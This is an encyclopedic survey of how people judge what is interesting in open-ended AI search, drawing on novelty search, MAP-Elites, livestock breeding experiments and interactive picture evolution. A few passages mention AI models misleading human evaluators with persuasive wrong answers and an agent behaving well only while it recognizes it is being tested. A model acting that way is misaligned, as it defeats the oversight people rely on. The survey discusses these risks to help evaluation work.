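# Human Judgment of What Is Interesting in Open-Ended AI Systems

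## Open-ended search and the need for a judge

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods designed to keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no final target. The products, known as artifacts, may be pictures, robot controllers, game weapons, programs or theorems. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted it, hoping to build AI systems that keep acquiring skills and making discoveries.

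Most open-ended AI systems run the same loop. The program holds a collection of artifacts, makes altered copies of some of them, keeps some of the copies, and makes the next round of copies from what it kept. Making variants is easy, since random changes are often enough. Choosing what to keep is harder and matters more, because each choice determines which parts of an enormous space the search can reach next.

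Ordinary optimization can use this loop too. A formula, called a fitness function in evolutionary computing, measures how close each candidate comes to a goal, and the program keeps the closest. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. Its selection rule nearly always directly expresses what the designer wants. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the rule is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce good results. Biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, which have no obvious connection to intelligence, yet it produced intelligence. Ecoffet and colleagues liken the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy.

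### Searching without a goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses the Chinese finger trap to explain why a search might give up its goal. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way out, but it doesn't work. Pushing them together looks like a step backwards, yet it loosens the trap. A program that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject the only useful one. That move is a stepping stone, a step that is valuable because of what it later leads to, though its value may not be apparent at first. An objective is called deceptive when it penalizes the stepping stones that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley's rule of thumb is that more ambitious objectives are more likely to be deceptive.

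Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards each artifact for behaving differently from earlier ones. The programmer decides what to record about behavior and how to measure the distance between two behaviors. The novelty of an artifact x is then its average distance from its k nearest neighbors, which the program finds among the current population and an archive of past novelties:

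ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbor. Artifacts in thinly visited regions score high, and those above a threshold enter the archive, so going back over old ground earns little. Take a two-legged robot learning to walk. At first it can only fall over, and novelty search rewards falling over in new ways. Once the ways of falling run short, the robot can only do something new by staying upright for a while.

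Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends ran close to the exit. When they rewarded robots for finishing near the exit, the search solved the harder of two mazes in 3 of 40 runs, about the same as picking parents at random (4 of 40). When they rewarded robots for finishing where no robot had finished before, it succeeded in 39 of 40. Novelty search doesn't need a goal, but someone still has to decide which differences count as novel, and here the experimenters had chosen to compare robots by where they finished. When they instead described each robot only by its fitness, so that two robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the exit, success fell to 11 of 40. Recording 200 positions per robot instead of one made little difference.

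Pure novelty search also ignores how good an artifact is. Quality-diversity search takes this into account by keeping the best artifact found in each of many categories, whereas ordinary optimization keeps only the best overall. *Quality Diversity* (2016) compares this to nature, where species face their strongest competition within their own niche. The standard method is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains using robot design. A user picks a performance measure, say speed, and some dimensions of interest, say height and weight, and divides those dimensions into a grid. The program places some random designs in the grid. It then picks an occupied cell at random, alters the design in it, and measures the offspring's speed, height and weight. The offspring takes the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or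 holds a slower robot. Repeating this yields a map of the fastest robot found for each combination of height and weight.

In MAP-Elites, human judgment comes at the start, when the user chooses the categories that form the grid. The search can fill the grid, but it cannot add a kind of category the user never thought of. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) identifies dividing up the behavior space as the main challenge of MAP-Elites, because the right division depends heavily on the problem, and proposes an unsupervised alternative. Researchers still usually choose the division themselves. *DEI* (2026), for example, breeds programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer memory and sorts them along two hand-picked axes: code length multiplied by average lifespan, and the share of memory a program touches.

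### A definition with an observer in it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines open-endedness, the goal of all these methods. A system is open-ended from an observer's perspective if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. The observer, which may be a person or a program, has a statistical model that predicts later artifacts from earlier ones, and a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Here ℓ(t, T) is the loss when a model built from the first t artifacts predicts artifact number T, and E is the average over any randomness in the artifacts.

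The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ > T such that

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any future artifact, and a still later one will be harder to predict. The system is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

This time the artifact stays fixed and the observer's experience varies. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts that artifact better.

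Hughes and colleagues use two broken televisions to show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first television shows uniform random noise. It is learnable, because the observer's model gets closer to the true distribution of the pixels over time. But every frame comes from that same distribution, so a frozen model predicts a frame from next year as well as it predicts the next frame, and the television is not novel. In the second case, someone uses a remote control to keep switching the noisy television to a new, arbitrary distribution. Each switch can surprise the observer, so the television may be novel. It is not learnable, however, because past channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not generally reduce the observer's loss.

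"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" illustrates an open-ended system with a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, yet each paper helps with the next. Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. In the paper's example of a system that designs aircraft, a mouse might find the designs novel but could not learn from them, while an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them and find nothing new. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that trains on billions of variants of simulated tasks, counts as open-ended over about a month of training, after which its novelty starts to level off.

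Neither inequality measures the quality of the artifacts. Hughes and colleagues state explicitly that interestingness enters their definition through the observer's choice of loss, so the interesting parts of an artifact are whatever the observer decides is useful to learn about. In their example, a student reading a paper ignores the font and studies the method. But a loss that scored only fonts would fit the definition equally well, and under it a laboratory whose science had stagnated could qualify as open-ended if its papers kept changing fonts. The definition requires a judge but doesn't specify one, though Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the pre-eminent observers because the point is to make things that are valuable to people.

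A human judge fits the definition of the formal observer poorly in two respects. Hughes and colleagues require the observer's loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, because otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts, invent better ones and declare the system open-ended. Woolley and Stanley (2012), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, instead expect a person's criteria to change during a search, and their main reason for involving a person is that this makes it possible to pursue unexpected finds. The formal observer also only watches, whereas a person who picks the next generation's parents is much closer to what Hughes and colleagues call a proxy observer, which sits inside the system and guides what it produces.

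Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behavior forever without getting better at anything. They work with bandits, simple environments in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. For each level of expected reward, they measure the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to choose an action that attains it. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which this minimum, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A bandit with finitely many actions is not open-ended, because identifying the best action takes only a limited amount of information. This definition rules out useless novelty, but it takes the reward as given, so whoever writes the reward must still decide what is worth having.

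### Why a formula will not do

The easiest judge to use would be a formula for interest that a programmer writes once. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that such formulas consistently fall short, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The novelty score in the maze experiments illustrates this. Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the harder maze, so that robots could leave it. A robot could then earn a high novelty score by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from its predecessors, without learning to get around a wall. Novelty search had solved the closed maze in 39 of 40 runs, but it solved this one in only 5 of 100. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100, so this failure is not a reason to return to objectives.

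Zhang and colleagues argue that requiring an agent to make progress at its tasks is not enough to keep it on worthwhile ones. It could go on learning to arrange silverware in slightly new configurations indefinitely, and hardly any of those arrangements would be worth the time.

Mathematics has the longest record of attempts. Since the 1970s, programs that propose concepts and conjectures have used hand-written rules for what is interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) tested several such rules by counting how many concepts from a ground-truth list each one led a program to discover. The hand-written novelty rule did about as well as random choice. In three test settings, it found an average of 4.5, 5.1 and 2.3 listed concepts per run, while the best rule from an evolutionary search over programs found 10.2, 22.4 and 11.3. The best hand-written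 rule, which favored simple concepts, did better than the novelty rule but could not cope with more complex material. The winning rule's success depended on the list of right answers, which served as a judge. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) uses human judgment more directly, learning from mathematicians' selections how much weight to give each feature of a theorem.

None of this proves that a good formula is impossible. But *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026), a project to improve automatic scores for research novelty, concedes that all such metrics can be gamed and recommends them as an aid to human judgment.

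### Four roles for a person

People can do the judging in several ways, which differ mainly in how much attention they require and how directly the judgments affect the search.

In interactive evolution, a person chooses the parents of every generation. The program displays a panel of candidates, the person picks the appealing ones, and the program breeds the next panel from them. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, worked this way. The person's taste guides the search directly, but the person has to make a decision in every round.

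Alternatively, the program can record what people do with the artifacts and count each use as a vote. A game that evolves weapons might count how often players fire each one. This implicit selection requires no extra effort from users, but people use things for many reasons besides finding them interesting.

A model can also stand in for people by predicting what they would find interesting. OMNI uses a language model for this, on the theory that such models have learned human notions of interest from human writing. The model can make as many judgments as the search needs, and people influence the search only through what the model has learned from them.

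Finally, a person can let the search run and then review its output. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, list three ways to do this: monitoring what the system generates, filtering which artifacts pass into the next round, and stepping in when something looks unsafe. A reviewer who only accepts or rejects artifacts cannot obtain one that the search never proposed.

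Real systems mix these roles, and all of them raise two worries. The first is that people are too slow. The successful novelty-search runs on the closed maze took about 35,000 evaluations on average, and a person judging one per second would need almost ten hours to get through them. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a system that evolves programs, which took roughly a million iterations to find a useful new method for packing items into bins. Judging those at the same pace would take more than eleven days nonstop. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that interactive search can require too much human labor to be practical. Measuring novelty raises the same difficulty. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), a study of creativity in AI agents, rates human annotation as the most reliable signal but notes that it does not scale beyond small samples.

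The other worry is that a search can produce artifacts that win people's approval without deserving it, because selection favors whatever wins approval. Similarly, a robot outside the maze could score as novel without learning to navigate. Sheth and colleagues point to evidence that language models can learn to mislead human evaluators with persuasive but incorrect answers, and they warn that a model of interestingness may itself be misaligned with human values. Counting use and training a model, the obvious remedies for slow human judgment, make this problem harder to avoid. Both save human attention by putting a proxy between the person and the search, and the search can exploit flaws in the proxy too.

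## Plant and animal breeding as a precedent

Plant and animal breeders were steering evolution thousands of years before anyone tried it on a computer. Like users of interactive evolution, they pick the parents of each generation. Because the record of breeding is so long, it shows how repeated selection changes a population, including traits that nobody was selecting for.

### Methodical and unconscious selection

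Charles Darwin opened *The Origin of Species* (1859) with domestic breeds and distinguished two ways people make them. In methodical selection, a breeder sets out to produce a definite result. The pigeon breeder John Sebright used to say he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak. In unconscious selection, people just try to own good animals and breed from the best they have. A man who keeps pointers does this with no thought of altering the breed, but Darwin was sure that the habit would alter it over centuries. Buckley and Burgess each bred Leicester sheep from the same original stock for more than fifty years without outside blood. Their flocks ended up looking like different varieties, which neither man had intended.

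Unconscious selection is close to open-ended search because it has no target. Darwin's example is the fantail pigeon, whose ancestor may have had just fourteen slightly spread tail feathers. Whoever first picked out such a bird "never dreamed" what its descendants would become. The bird was a stepping stone, and it survived because someone found it interesting at the time. Darwin thought that the more unusual a feature was when it first appeared, the more likely it was to attract a breeder's attention, and that people value any novelty in something they own. Selection gained an objective once fanciers agreed on a standard for a breed. Darwin observed that they then rejected slight differences as faults, including differences they might once have prized.

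Darwin wrote that people can select only among variations that nature has already produced, and can hardly select anything that isn't visible from the outside. They also need large numbers to choose from. One writer he cites thought that the sheep in parts of Yorkshire could never improve because poor owners kept them in small lots. Breeders must control mating too, and cats had few distinct breeds because they roam at night and are hard to pair. Selection also requires close attention. Breeders of merino sheep in Saxony put each animal on a table and studied it three times, months apart, before making their final choice. Darwin reckoned that not one man in a thousand had the eye to become an eminent breeder.

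### Predicting the response

Twentieth-century geneticists turned the breeder's craft into arithmetic. The breeder's equation predicts how far one round of selection will move a population:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the gap between the average of the chosen parents and the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic effects parents reliably pass on. The response, R, is the resulting change in the average from one generation to the next. If a flock averages 100 units on some trait, the chosen parents average 110, and the heritability is 0.3, the offspring should average 103, a gain of 3 units. The parents owed the other 7 units to things like good feeding and luck, which their offspring don't inherit. If the heritability is zero, selection doesn't change the average, however well the breeder judges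 the animals.

The equation works best over short periods. *Univariate and Multivariate Selection* (Walsh, 2016) explains that heritability usually gives satisfactory predictions for a few generations, but the original measurements lose their predictive power once selection has substantially changed the frequencies of the genes involved.

Choosing for one trait also changes others, because many genes affect several traits and some genes tend to travel together. If a breeder selects for trait X, the expected change per generation in another trait, Y, is

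CR_Y = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_Y.

Here i is the selection differential for X divided by the standard deviation of X, so it measures how strict the selection is. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation r_A runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the heritable parts of the two traits rise and fall together.

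Suppose a farmer selects cows for milk yield and ignores fertility. A vet scores fertility on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the selection intensity i is 1, the square roots of heritability are h_X = 0.6 for milk and h_Y = 0.5 for fertility, and the genetic correlation r_A between the two traits is −0.4, then fertility changes by 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (−0.4) × 10 = −1.2 points per generation. If those values held for ten generations, the herd's average fertility score would fall by 12 points.

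The owner might not foresee this. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, points out that the observed correlation between two traits mixes genetic causes with environmental ones. Good feed could raise both milk and fertility, so that the best milkers looked like the most fertile cows even though the genes that increased their milk reduced their fertility.

### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment in deliberate selection, breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness and nothing else. Many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails and patchy coats. Belyaev wanted to test his suspicion that these traits were by-products of choosing for tameness, which might alter genes that regulate development.

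Belyaev's colleague Trut describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Belyaev began with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup monthly from the age of one month to six or seven months, offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team scored the foxes for tameness at sexual maturity and, in later years, typically let no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. It did not train the foxes, and it limited their contact with people, so that any change in tameness would have to come from their genes.

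Trut and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to an experimenter. With such strict selection, tameness should therefore increase quickly. If tameness follows a bell curve, the chosen parents would be about 1.7 standard deviations tamer than average, and the breeder's equation would give a gain of roughly 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

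By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team had to add a new top class, the "domesticated elite". Trut's later account in Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* puts the elite at 2 percent of the foxes at that point. They made up 18 percent of pups by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent of the population after 30 to 35 generations. Selection did not work for every trait. Fur farmers had tried for decades, without success, to breed foxes that would reproduce more than once a year. Trut attributes this to wild foxes having little or no genetic variation in the timing of reproduction, which left the farmers almost nothing to select.

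The origin of the experiment's foxes has since become controversial. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to fur farms in eastern Canada, where breeders had been selecting foxes for appearance and behavior since the late nineteenth century. Maternal DNA from 24 of the experiment's foxes indicated Canadian ancestry in every case, and a photograph from 1922 shows a Canadian fur farmer holding a fox in his arms. Trut had said that the founders were tamer than wild foxes, but popular accounts often described them as wild. Belyaev was largely concentrating a tameness that some of the foxes already had. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he abandoned the attempt.

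Lord and colleagues also questioned whether selection for tameness produces the by-products that biologists call the domestication syndrome. They required evidence that a trait appeared or spread when selection began, that it was more common in the selected animals, and that tamer individuals were more likely to have it. They found no species that met all three conditions. White patches occurred in 12 percent of the selected foxes and 1 percent of the unselected ones, but they had already appeared on the Canadian farms. Drooping ears were rare in both groups, at 0.23 and 0.17 percent. A small number of animals had founded the population at each of three stages, so chance alone could have produced large genetic differences between the groups.

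Other biologists defended the syndrome. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020) calls those conditions too restrictive and argues for a small core of shared traits, though it concedes there is little evidence that single genes with many effects cause them. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* relays the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's objection that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes hardly shows that it doesn't exist. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied that the only trait domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of what "domesticated" means.

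This dispute is about which traits besides tameness changed in the foxes, so it has limited bearing on the question of steering. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ heritably in their social development. People selected for tameness and got it, but they started with foxes that were already partly tame.

### Choosing hens by the cage

The fox breeders could test directly for the trait they wanted. Egg producers had a harder problem. They kept several hens to a cage, where the birds pecked one another, sometimes fatally. Breeding from the best individual layers did not help, because a hen can do well by harming her cage mates.

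*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that started in 1982. Muir changed what the breeder judged by housing the daughters of each cockerel together in a cage, then keeping or rejecting the family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 percent, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation. Mortality was 9.1 percent in an unselected line housed one hen to a cage, so by the sixth generation the selected hens survived about as well in shared cages as unselected hens did alone.

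In *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014) explain this with a theory by the geneticist Bruce Griffing. A gene can affect both the hen that carries it and the hens around her. If genes that are good for the carrier tend to be bad for her neighbors, selecting the best individuals makes the group worse. Selecting whole families takes both effects into account, and Griffing showed that, in theory, it always improves the group.

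Muir and colleagues also describe a comparison between the group-selected hens and a commercial line that breeders had kept selecting for about twenty years by the egg output of hens in single cages. The commercial hens laid more than the group-selected ones when caged alone. In cages of twelve, 89 percent of the commercial hens died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 20 percent of the group-selected hens and 54 percent of a control line from the older stock. Those figures overstate deaths on farms, where producers trim beaks and dim the lights to limit pecking. Still, two decades of skilled selection had made the birds worse at living together, because the breeders had judged each hen in a cage where she could not harm others.

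*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes a similar result in quail. Researchers bred one line for the genes that affected a bird's own weight, and another for those genes together with the bird's effects on its cage mates. After six generations, the first line was no heavier and its mortality had risen, while the second had gained weight.

### Side effects of success

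Commercial livestock breeding shows correlated responses on the largest scale. According to *Beyond the Chicken*, breeders have increased the body mass of broilers (chickens raised for meat) by about 300 percent in 60 years. Heart disorders, limb deformities and lameness are now common in these birds, and some of the physiological damage is hard to see. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* offers a general mechanism in which selection for production may divert an animal's limited resources from all its other functions. It cites a meta-analysis in which selection for faster growth had a large negative effect on the immune function of poultry.

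Dairy cows have followed the same course. *Protection of Dairy Cattle in the EU* reports that milk production per cow has more than doubled in forty years. The European Food Safety Authority concluded that long-term selection for yield is the major cause of the cows' poor health and welfare. The highest-yielding animals spend long periods using more energy than they take in. *Research in Reproduction* links this energy deficit to their infertility, though it allows for other causes, and reports that about 60 percent of pregnancy attempts fail.

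These reviews can't separate the effects of genes from those of farming as cleanly as Muir's experiment did, because feeding and housing changed over the same decades. Some researchers partly blame industry practices for lameness in broilers. But the reviews agree that breeders went wrong by ignoring some traits, which got worse as the traits they measured improved. van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021), in *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, note that past breeding goals centered on growth and neglected fertility, health and welfare.

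Flat-faced dogs show a different kind of failure, in which the feature people like causes the harm. Breeders have shortened the skulls of pugs and bulldogs without shortening the soft tissue inside to match. *Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* explains that the oversized palate and tongue then obstruct the airway, sometimes dangerously. *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?* reports that flat-faced dogs live 4.1 years less than dogs with longer muzzles, yet have become dramatically more popular.

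Better information about the animals would not be enough to correct the preference for flat-faced dogs, because many owners already know about the health problems. In *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship*, Packer, O'Neill and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, bulldogs and French bulldogs. The owners reported eye ulcers, infected skin folds and obstructed breathing among their dogs' most common disorders. In a Danish survey, *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*, more than half of French bulldog owners considered the breed less healthy than others. Yet 64 percent thought their own dog healthier than other French bulldogs, and more than 80 percent wanted another.

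### How far the precedent carries

Ecoffet and colleagues use the history of breeding to ask whether people could make the products of an open-ended search safe after the search has created them. Their encouraging examples are dogs, which people bred from wolves, and Belyaev's foxes. Evolution produced the ancestors of both without regard for human wishes, and breeders then made the descendants friendly. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that such creatures can be very responsive to "posthoc directed shaping". But they also point out that "killer bees" came from an attempt to increase honey production, and that cane toads, which people released in Australia to deal with another problem, caused ecological havoc without solving it. They recommend humility about predicting the effects of an intervention in a complex ecology.

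The encouraging examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Farms had bred the foxes for decades before Belyaev began selecting among them. Trut describes an unresolved debate about dogs, over whether people domesticated wolves deliberately or wolves first adapted to living near people. In the discouraging examples, nobody chose which bees and toads reproduced once they were loose, so those examples aren't evidence about selective breeding. A fair conclusion is that people can shape a population as long as they control which of its members reproduce.

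Even that control doesn't guarantee a good result. Breeders controlled the reproduction of the hens, broilers and bulldogs, and selection worked, but the traits people had chosen to reward caused problems.

A person judging an open-ended AI system would also lack some of a breeder's advantages, including time. Belyaev's team went through 45,000 foxes in 40 years, or about three a day, and handled each pup repeatedly before deciding whether to breed it. A single successful novelty search on the closed maze took nearly as many evaluations as there were foxes in the whole experiment. A slow process gives people time to notice and reverse a harmful trend, though the dogs show that breeders may not want to.

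Breeders can also watch the whole animal as it eats, moves, ages and interacts with other animals. This helps only if they watch it in the right setting, as Muir did, and even then much about the animal stays hidden. Muir and colleagues expect genetic markers to help breeders select for traits that are difficult to measure, such as cannibalism. The internal workings of an evolved AI system could be even harder to judge. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if a search invented new neural architectures of even moderate complexity, understanding them might take an inordinate amount of human effort.

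Finally, a fox doesn't know it is being tested, so it can't work out what the experimenter wants and act tame only until it has bred. Animals can still score well for bad reasons, as the commercial hens did, but a breeder who moves them to a shared cage will find out. An AI agent that could recognize a test might behave well in the second test too.

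## Interactive evolution with a single person choosing

Interactive evolution is selective breeding on a computer, where a generation takes seconds instead of a year. A session usually starts with a grid of pictures that the program has made more or less at random. The person chooses from the grid, the program breeds new pictures from those choices, and this repeats until a picture seems worth saving or the person has had enough.

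*Querying Across Time to Interactively Evolve Animations* (Tweraser, Gillespie and Schrum, 2018) describes a typical breeding step. The program copies the chosen pictures unchanged into the next grid and fills the remaining places with their offspring. It makes some offspring by copying one parent's genes with a few random changes (mutation), and others by combining genes from two parents (crossover) and then mutating the result. The genes are the numbers or formulas from which the program draws a picture, and the set of rules for turning genes into pictures is called the encoding. The person choosing can ignore the genes and the encoding and judge only what appears on the screen.

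### From biomorphs to evolved images

This line of research began with a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book about how cumulative selection can produce great complexity. The program drew branching figures called biomorphs, whose shape depended on nine numerical genes. As Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, a parent sat in the middle of the screen, surrounded by fourteen offspring with slightly different genes. When the user clicked on one, it moved to the center and produced fourteen offspring of its own. Each biomorph had only one parent, so there was no crossover. Starting from a simple tree, Dawkins bred figures that looked like insects and flowers.

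In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, Sims (1991) applied the idea to plants and pictures, using a supercomputer to draw 20 to 40 candidates at a time. The user picked one or two as parents. Each plant had 21 genes, scaled from 0 to 1. A typical setting gave each gene a 20 percent chance of changing, by up to 0.4 in either direction, so about four genes changed per offspring. Users usually needed 5 to 20 generations to reach an acceptable plant.

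A fixed list of genes limits what can evolve, so for his pictures Sims used formulas that could grow. Each formula calculated the color of a pixel from its position. A mutation might replace one function with another, wrap a formula inside a new function, or copy one part of a formula over another. Crossover could insert any piece of one parent into any part of the other. In Sims's example, two short formulas could produce 61 different offspring this way, compared with four if the parents were mixed only where their structures lined up.

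Interesting pictures often took at least 10 to 40 generations to evolve, and users usually gave up trying to understand the formulas behind them. Sims noticed that users could either pursue a goal or just follow whatever looked interesting. The second approach is open-ended search with a person as the judge.

Ten years later, Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2001) surveyed about 250 papers and found that the method had spread well beyond art. It suited problems where people could recognize a good result but couldn't write down what made it good. One group used it to tune hearing aids, since only the wearer can tell how one sounds. Another worked with professional tasters at a Berlin coffee roaster to blend five kinds of bean, and produced a blend that the tasters couldn't distinguish from the coffee they were trying to match. When people used the method to light a computer-generated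 scene, it significantly helped those with little or no experience, but not experienced designers, who knew what they wanted and could set the lights faster by hand.

### Growing pictures from small networks

Picbreeder and many later systems use an encoding that Stanley (2007) presented in *Compositional pattern producing networks*. A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a network of simple functions that the program runs once for every pixel. Its inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, which run from −1 to 1 across the picture, and usually the distance from the center and a constant. Each node multiplies each input by the weight of its link, adds the results, and applies its own function to the total. That function might be a sine, which repeats, or a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve symmetric around zero. The network's outputs set the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

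An algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves these networks. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced it for neural networks that performed tasks such as balancing poles on a moving cart. NEAT starts with the inputs linked directly to the outputs and no nodes in between. Mutations then change the weights, add links, or insert a node into an existing link. The search therefore begins with only a few weights to adjust and gains more as the network grows.

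Crossover is difficult when the parents' networks have different shapes, because the program has to match up their corresponding parts. NEAT solves this by giving every new link a serial number that its descendants inherit. When two networks are crossed, the program lines up their links by number. It takes each matching link from either parent at random and the unmatched ones from the fitter parent. NEAT also normally divides the population into species, so that a network with a new part has time to make use of it before competing with the whole population. Stanley left out species when a person was choosing, because that person can protect an unusual new network by picking it.

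A small example shows how much one added node can do. Suppose a CPPN has one input, x, and one output, brightness, joined by a link of weight 1. A brightness of 0 or less is black and 1 is white. The left half of the picture is black, and the right half brightens steadily toward the edge. NEAT now inserts a node with the Gaussian function e^(−4z²), where z is the node's input. By NEAT's rule, the link into the new node gets a weight of 1 and the link out of it keeps the old weight, which is also 1. The brightness becomes e^(−4x²):

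| Position x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brightness after | 0.02 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The picture is now a bright vertical band that fades to black on both sides, and its left half mirrors its right. Stanley and Miikkulainen chose their rule for weights so that a new node would disturb the network as little as possible. That works with their S-shaped function, which is nearly a straight line near zero. A Gaussian does not resemble a straight line, so the same mutation changes the whole picture.

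Later mutations can build on the symmetry. If NEAT inserts a sine node after the Gaussian, any stripes the node creates will come in mirrored pairs. If NEAT instead adds a direct link of weight 0.2 from x to brightness, the picture becomes slightly lopsided, with brightness falling to 0.27 at x = −0.5 and rising to 0.47 at x = 0.5.

### How the encoding shares in the direction

Like Darwin's breeders, the person choosing can select only among the variations that appear, and the encoding determines which variations are possible. Dawkins discovered how much this matters when he expanded the biomorphs from nine genes to sixteen. New genes for symmetry let him breed shapes like flowers and butterflies, and new genes for segmentation produced bodies with repeated parts, like a centipede's. Dawkins had to program these genes himself because selection could not have added them.

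CPPNs are far less restricted and can in principle represent any image (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). But some images may be very unlikely to appear in one person's session, and the choice of functions affects the odds. Picbreeder used sine, cosine, Gaussian, an S-shaped curve and a function that leaves its input unchanged. Secretan and colleagues chose these to capture regularities common in nature, such as symmetry and repetition. They left out the blurs and gradients that Sims had used, arguing that such functions can make appealing pictures but may narrow the search. Their own set still favors symmetrical and repetitive pictures, so their choice of functions influenced every grid that users saw.

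Tweraser and colleagues let the user make some of these decisions. Some checkboxes control which functions new nodes can use, and others switch off the network's inputs. For example, a user who switches off every input except y and the constant will see only horizontal bands. This gives the user more control, but only over options the programmers thought to include.

Interactive evolution would be hopeless without some such narrowing. A picture of 500 by 400 pixels in ordinary 24-bit color takes 4.8 million bits to specify, and nearly all the possible pictures look like static. Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs with random choices in place of a person's. The encoding gave the results much more structure than random pixels, but they didn't resemble anything familiar.

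### How much a choice can convey

Takagi considered human fatigue the biggest remaining problem in the field, because a person has to keep pace with a computer that never tires. He put the usual maximum at 10 or 20 generations, though this was a rule of thumb from his survey and not a measurement of when people quit. Still, Sims gave a figure of at least 10 to 40 generations for many interesting pictures, which suggests that people would often stop too early.

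Information theory gives a way to quantify the bottleneck. Choosing one of n equally likely options conveys log₂ n bits. One pick from 15 pictures therefore conveys at most

log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits,

and 20 rounds convey at most about 78 bits. The true figure is lower whenever the program could have partly predicted the choice. If only two of the pictures are ever serious contenders, each pick conveys no more than one bit.

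Seventy-eight bits is far too few to determine the details of a picture that takes millions of bits to specify. It is few even for Sims's plants, which have 21 genes. Spread evenly, it comes to 3.7 bits per gene, enough to narrow each one to about a thirteenth of its range.

Despite this bound, the person can have considerable influence. Twenty picks from 15 pictures can occur in 15²⁰, or about 3 × 10²³, different sequences, and each could lead to a different result. The bound does not limit how complex or good the result can be, because the encoding and the random mutations supply information too. Each pick may also draw on everything the person knows about pictures, even though the program receives only the position of a click.

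People often don't need to find one exact output. Takagi notes that outputs a user can't tell apart are equally good, so the search only has to reach the right region. In one experiment, children bred the movements of Lego robots and got interesting behavior from a population of nine after five to seven generations. If they picked one robot per generation, their choices conveyed at most about 22 bits of information in total.

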